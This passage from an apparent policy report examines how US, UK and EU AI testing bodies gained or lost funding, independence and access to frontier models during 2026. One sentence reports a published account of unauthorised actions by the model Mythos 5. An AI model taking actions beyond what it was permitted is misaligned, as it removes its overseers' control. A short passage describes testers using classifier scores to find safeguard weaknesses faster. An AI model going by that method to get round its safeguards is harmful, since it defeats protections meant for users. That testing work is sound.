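Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a detailed account of what a model can attack may help an attacker. But Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, gave an example of what would be lost in the halt. In a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, he cited public reports in which CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so the case for keeping such findings secret is weak. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked only that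 CAISI publish "to the extent possible". By August, other members of Congress were also asking about the halt.

Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director. In the autumn the centre got its third name in three years, after the president began calling AI "super intelligence". NIST's page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* by 30 September.

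In November ABC News reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress's 2026 spending deal barred agencies from moving offices or employees without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. An informal arrangement might avoid that requirement, and it would leave Congress with less to examine.

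### Whether closeness to the president helps

Some people think the new arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience supports this view, since the taskforce that became UK AISI grew quickly while it reported to the prime minister. A president who relied on the centre's advice might also defend it against cuts.

UK AISI has continued to publish its findings, including some that embarrassed developers. CAISI had stopped publishing before it moved closer to the White House, so if an official softened a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. The critics quoted by ABC News are worried about what could happen, and the administration could address much of their concern by letting CAISI publish again.

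Two sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was testing models and doing research as before, despite the halt. Its skills may have suffered less than its reputation that year. Over time, though, secrecy could also reduce its capacity, because researchers like to publish and members of Congress are more likely to fund work they can see.

### The $20 million bill

Congress normally funds a federal programme in two steps. An authorisation law sets out what the programme should do and how much Congress may give it, and a separate appropriation provides the money. CAISI has only had appropriations. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

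That is twice the centre's current allocation but less than the $27 million or $28 million that the president requested for 2027. It would pay for at most 57 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

Obernolte tried to raise the amount with an amendment for $100 million. Roll Call and FedScoop both report that he offered it at the meeting on 25 June, and the House Science Committee's record lists it as withdrawn. Transformer reported that the House's spending rule had stopped larger amounts before anyone could formally introduce them. Its account seems to be wrong for this amendment, although other members may have dropped theirs earlier.

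The rule could still explain why he withdrew the amendment. Obernolte said that nobody yet knew the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which would make sense if a larger sum could have blocked the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

The committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to none. It had added several duties by voice vote, but no money for them: work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in autonomous AI research. These assessments are among the most important tasks if transformative AI comes soon. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If that cap became law, it could limit CAISI's growth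 even after its budget rose.

The bill would put CAISI into law, so a later administration could not abolish it on its own, and that security might help CAISI recruit staff. But a president could probably still replace its director or restrict its reports unless the law specifically prevented this.

### Where the money stood in December

The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363 by early December. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

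A more controversial bill would give CAISI a larger sum. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November, says House Republicans hoped an AI bill from the summer would pass before January. The bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It is probably a version of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported in July that most Democrats objected to this, which had all but ended the draft's chances. Members who want a larger CAISI but oppose overriding state laws may therefore have to vote against the funding.

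| Proposal for CAISI | Amount a year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing allocation | Up to $10 million | Continued by a temporary spending law |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved in committee |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Awaiting a decision by Congress |
| Broader AI bill | $100 million | Not passed |

Appropriators could increase CAISI's budget without either bill, since they already fund it without an authorisation. But Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, a temporary law funds programmes until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. The article concerns military construction, but CAISI presumably depends on the same law. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend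 More Than House* reported that in late November Congress still had not agreed on overall spending totals.

The House Appropriations Committee has approved a bill that would cut NIST's main research account by $119 million, to $725 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the vote, in May, followed party lines. A month earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organisations, including a software trade association as well as safety groups, had asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. CAISI could still receive more, but it would be competing with laboratories whose funding was being cut.

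The Senate's draft provides more money overall. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81.1 billion for the agencies the bill covers, compared with $75.2 billion in the president's request, and supports AI research at NIST. Congress also rejected deep cuts to NIST the year before, so the House figure may not become law.

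A shortage of money does not explain CAISI's small budget. The $100 million Obernolte wants for CAISI is about 0.12 per cent of what Congress gave Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies in 2026. The administration was willing to spend much more on controlling exports than on evaluating AI models. The president's request would nearly double funding for the Commerce Department's export control bureau, from $235 million to $450 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That increase is more than twice what Obernolte wants for CAISI.

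### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus that plans to write AI bills and look into incidents as they happen.

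A president can veto laws, however, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. New duties for developers are therefore difficult to pass if the president opposes them. Funding for CAISI is easier to pass, because Congress can include it in a large spending bill that the president has other reasons to sign. If Congress extends the temporary funding past 3 January, the new majority will write the final 2027 budget.

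The cooperation behind earlier bills may also be weakening. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier safety from both parties but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

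More support for oversight might also benefit a different agency. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the NSA to review powerful models before their release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Under such a law, a shortage of evaluators would weaken the government's authority, because models would be released without review.

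### Why Britain and the EU differ

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept UK AISI, which its Conservative predecessor had founded, and later promised it more money. Like CAISI, the institute went a long time without a permanent director. An interim director, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over in September 2025, and the institute was still looking for a permanent one in June 2026. It kept testing models and publishing results anyway, so the lack of a permanent director cannot by itself explain CAISI's troubles.

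British support has limits, since the same Labour government had planned a flat budget until 2030. The institute also has no more legal protection than CAISI. A British government with a majority can usually pass its budget without the opposition's agreement, which helped ministers add £120 million in a single announcement. A hostile prime minister could cut the institute's funding just as easily. The institute has been stable because both main parties wanted to keep it.

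Party competition is not an obvious explanation for CAISI's difficulties. Democrats and Republicans voted together for H.R. 9363, and Budd belongs to the president's party. The White House, rather than the opposition, removed the director and stopped the reports. Still, CAISI began under President Biden, so its supporters had to persuade a new administration to keep it.

Developers also have more political weight in Washington than in London. Business leaders helped decide what happened to Mythos and Fable, and the administration prefers companies to police themselves. But the industry does not uniformly oppose government testing. OpenAI has asked for a better-funded CAISI, and developers can benefit from a skilled government evaluator, especially one that cannot stop a release.

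A firm legal basis can slow a political retreat from AI oversight, but it cannot prevent one. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European companies had asked for more time. The delay left the AI Office's separate powers over general-purpose models in place. It also required the European Parliament and the member states to approve a change in the law, whereas CAISI's reports stopped without a vote.

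### How quickly politics can reverse

Political resistance does not look permanent. Britain went from a flat budget to a large increase in a year. The US administration at first dismissed warnings about AI, then organised a voluntary accord with developers within months. A new director could let CAISI publish again almost immediately.

However, an oversight body can lose staff faster than it can replace them. The White House removed Burns in four days, while under the earlier assumptions a useful new evaluator takes 10 to 26 months to put in place. A body growing at UK AISI's past rate would need about five months to recover from losing a quarter of its staff. CAISI has no such growth, so it may be unable to replace any specialists it loses until Congress provides more money.

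Frequent reversals also make later expansion harder. Engineers have reason to hesitate before joining CAISI, because its priorities, leadership and right to publish all changed within a year. Developers may likewise hesitate to share confidential information, because the officials who promise to protect it may soon be gone. Multi-year funding and a legal right to publish would address both concerns better than a single large budget, which the next Congress could cut.

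## Dependence on developers for access, tools and information

Even a well-funded testing body with political support cannot test a model it does not have. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, which Business Standard describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

Testing bodies depend on others for models to test, for information about what happens inside developers, for AI tools and computing power, and for the consent of the developer's home government. They can lose one of these and keep the others. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the time it lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

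### What voluntary agreements provide

CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. NIST's announcement describes product improvements as voluntary. It mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withdraws.

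The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with developers are meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers secure their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The results can be useful quickly. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, ministers cited the institute's tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

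Some developers give testers much more than the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the two government bodies direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. An ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt worked, but a tester who can see the scores also learns whether a new wording came closer, and can find a weakness in fewer attempts. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

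Developers decide which models to share, when to share them and how much to explain. UK AISI, for example, has no right to learn how developers train their top models. Developers have some good reasons for caution, since a spy could hack or bribe an outsider who can read their code. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a study of closed models, proposes a matrix that sets types of access against their risks. This could make refusals easier to challenge, because a developer would have to name the risk it was worried about.

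The British government also keeps much of this access secret. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question from that January about whether four other developers had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on its tests. This secrecy may reassure developers, but it also lets a company stop supplying models without Parliament noticing.

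Ministers have not required developers by law to give access. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a written question about giving the institute statutory powers ("AI Security Institute"). She said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

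### How Washington gained a say over access

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users of an American model. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes the legal authority as rarely used and the security concern as undisclosed at the time. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

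Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered people defending computer networks in allied countries. During the ban, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute's staff could still use them that month.

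The government then became involved before models launched. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request before a release. President Trump had ordered a voluntary process for sharing models, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said it did not exist yet.

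By August, the government also had to approve the companies that received Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cyber models, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* reports that an official disputed this and said companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases. Whichever account is right, a developer that had lost two models for 18 days in June had a strong reason to ask Washington before sharing a new one abroad.

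### The dispute over UK testing

Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than ordinary models, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. On 9 September, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that UK AISI had not received the model, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared that American developers were becoming more protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a related fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future, under an unpublished framework.

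Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add international partners as soon as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that Anthropic had not singled out UK AISI, but it is unclear whether the company or the government proposed the limit.

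Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, answered questions about the missing model in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. The committee's members were already impatient with the institute. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1 and wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States did. He said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that "trusted relationships" let the institute test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

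The letter was a reasonable defence of the institute's work, but the institute could test a range of models without being able to test the one that mattered most. The first Mythos had caused alarm in April because of its cyber abilities. Without access to its successor, the institute could not measure for itself how much those abilities had grown.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. That week Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was at the United Nations promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

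The American request had a plausible security reason. If a model can find flaws in American computer systems, fewer people should have it until they are fixed. But a senior official claimed that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. The claim is hard to reconcile with that test unless American evaluators had finished with Astra early enough for British evaluators to take over.

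The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI, but this did not prevent the dispute. The White House made its request directly to the companies, so CAISI may have been unable to help even if it wanted to keep the agreement.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. The next day, Narayan said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits his lobbying for the reversal.

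Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so its work with OpenAI had evidently resumed. It is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

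### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

In its October Budget, Britain set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab and accepted an offer of up to £200 million in credits for using models from AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. If provided in full, the credits would be worth twice the public money and more than three years of UK AISI's planned budget.

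The credits could help a great deal. At the earlier exchange rate, £200 million is about $268 million, enough for 670 investigations the size of METR's into the Hugging Face break-in, which used about $400,000 of credits. Researchers could search a large scientific literature or test many possible defences without worrying about the bill for each attempt.

However, £200 million in credits is less useful to the lab than the same amount in cash, because the lab cannot use credits to pay biologists or buy equipment from another company. It could end up with more model output than its staff can check. The developer also sets the price of its models, and providing the credits probably costs it much less than their face value.

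The lab may also become dependent on the companies. If scientists build their methods around one developer's model, switching will be expensive when the credits run out. The company could also learn from their questions which biological threats worry the government, unless the models run on secure government computers. And because publicly available models refuse many questions about dangerous biology, the lab would probably need versions with fewer safeguards, which the companies would have to approve separately.

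The conflict of interest depends on what the lab uses Claude for. Using it to help design a vaccine is no more worrying than buying any other software, but using free Claude credits to judge whether Claude helps people make weapons would be much harder to defend. The government could reduce the problem by publishing the terms, paying cash for any tests of the donors' own models and making sure scientists can switch between developers.

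Britain's relationship with Anthropic was already partly commercial. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the renaming of UK AISI and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. There is no sign that the commercial relationship softened the institute's findings. The institute later published an account of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, which was probably unwelcome to Anthropic.

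More public computing power would solve only part of the problem. Five American cloud companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI industry, including £1.1 billion for hardware. British chips could run the institute's own tools and freely available models, but not Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic agreed to hand over a copy of the model's weights, which it would probably consider far too risky.

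### The European Commission's powers

The EU does not rely on goodwill alone. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, mostly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets it go through three steps:

1. It demands documents and other information from the developer.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it evaluates the model. It can ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to do the work.
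3. It requires the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers against a frontier developer yet. It does not have to announce every request for documents, so it may already have sent some.

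Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argued in April that public oversight needed both expertise, which Britain had, and legal power, which the EU had. The EU's AI Office had some frontier specialists, but on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years. It had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, first advertised in late 2024.

Legal power helps a regulator get information from developers even if it has few evaluators. A few officials can demand a safety report, and a company has more reason to be truthful if a false answer could cost it a billion euros. The officials still need to know enough to ask for the right documents and notice what is missing. Evaluating a model takes far more expertise. Outside experts could do this for the Commission, but most people with the necessary skills already work for developers or other testing bodies.

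The powers also depend on the developer doing business in Europe. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so the Act's duties probably did not apply to it. A developer would lose a lot of revenue by keeping an ordinary chatbot out of Europe, but much less by limiting a specialised cyber model to a few American partners. The US government could also forbid a company from giving foreigners access, as it did in June. The company would then have to break either American or European law, and an American company would be more likely to risk a fine in Europe.

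### Reasons for developers to cooperate

Developers shared models with UK AISI for years without any law requiring it. In return, skilled testers attack their models for free and may find flaws before criminals do. AISI points out that government evaluators can also use secret information about weapons and foreign threats that company staff do not have. Anthropic says that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than a single test. A record of cooperation also helps companies argue that compulsory testing is unnecessary.

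These reasons are strongest where the company and the government want the same thing, such as to fix a flaw that lets users obtain hacking advice. Their interests differ more when a finding might delay a profitable launch, or when a government wants to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research. ARI's *After Mythos* praises Anthropic for holding back the first Mythos but warns policymakers not to assume that other developers will do the same. The autumn dispute also shows that even a developer that wants to cooperate with a foreign government may not be free to do so.

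### Open-weight models

Evaluators can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because anyone can download them. They can also test these models more thoroughly than closed models, by examining their internal calculations or retraining them to remove their safeguards. Evaluators keep their copy, so neither a developer nor the White House can take it away.

UK AISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models show that relying on open weights is practical, but those models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, so evaluators who relied on open weights could be several releases behind. Testing of open-weight models also starts only after the public has them. The American review process does not change that, because it covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’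 AI models before release* (2026).

### Models in internal use

Governments can't rely on a developer's wish for a safe launch, or on open weights, to get access to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Anthropic was using Mythos internally from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before announcing it, according to *From Claude Mythos’ system card*, a discussion on LessWrong. Some outside companies also had it weeks before the announcement, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, another forum post.

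Six weeks is a fairly short delay. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks and eightfold in a year. A company might well hold back a model for a year if the model was more valuable for speeding up its own research than for sale, and officials who saw only released models would then have a badly outdated picture of what AI could do.

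Existing rules do little to reduce this dependence. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to share. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It does require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes a threshold of training computation, so the Commission may learn of a powerful model before its release. But this duty applies only to companies that offer their models in Europe, and it does not include testing the model.

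Companies' own commitments also have gaps. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. Without a legal duty to report such use, or an evaluator already working inside the company, a government may not know there is a model it could ask for access to.
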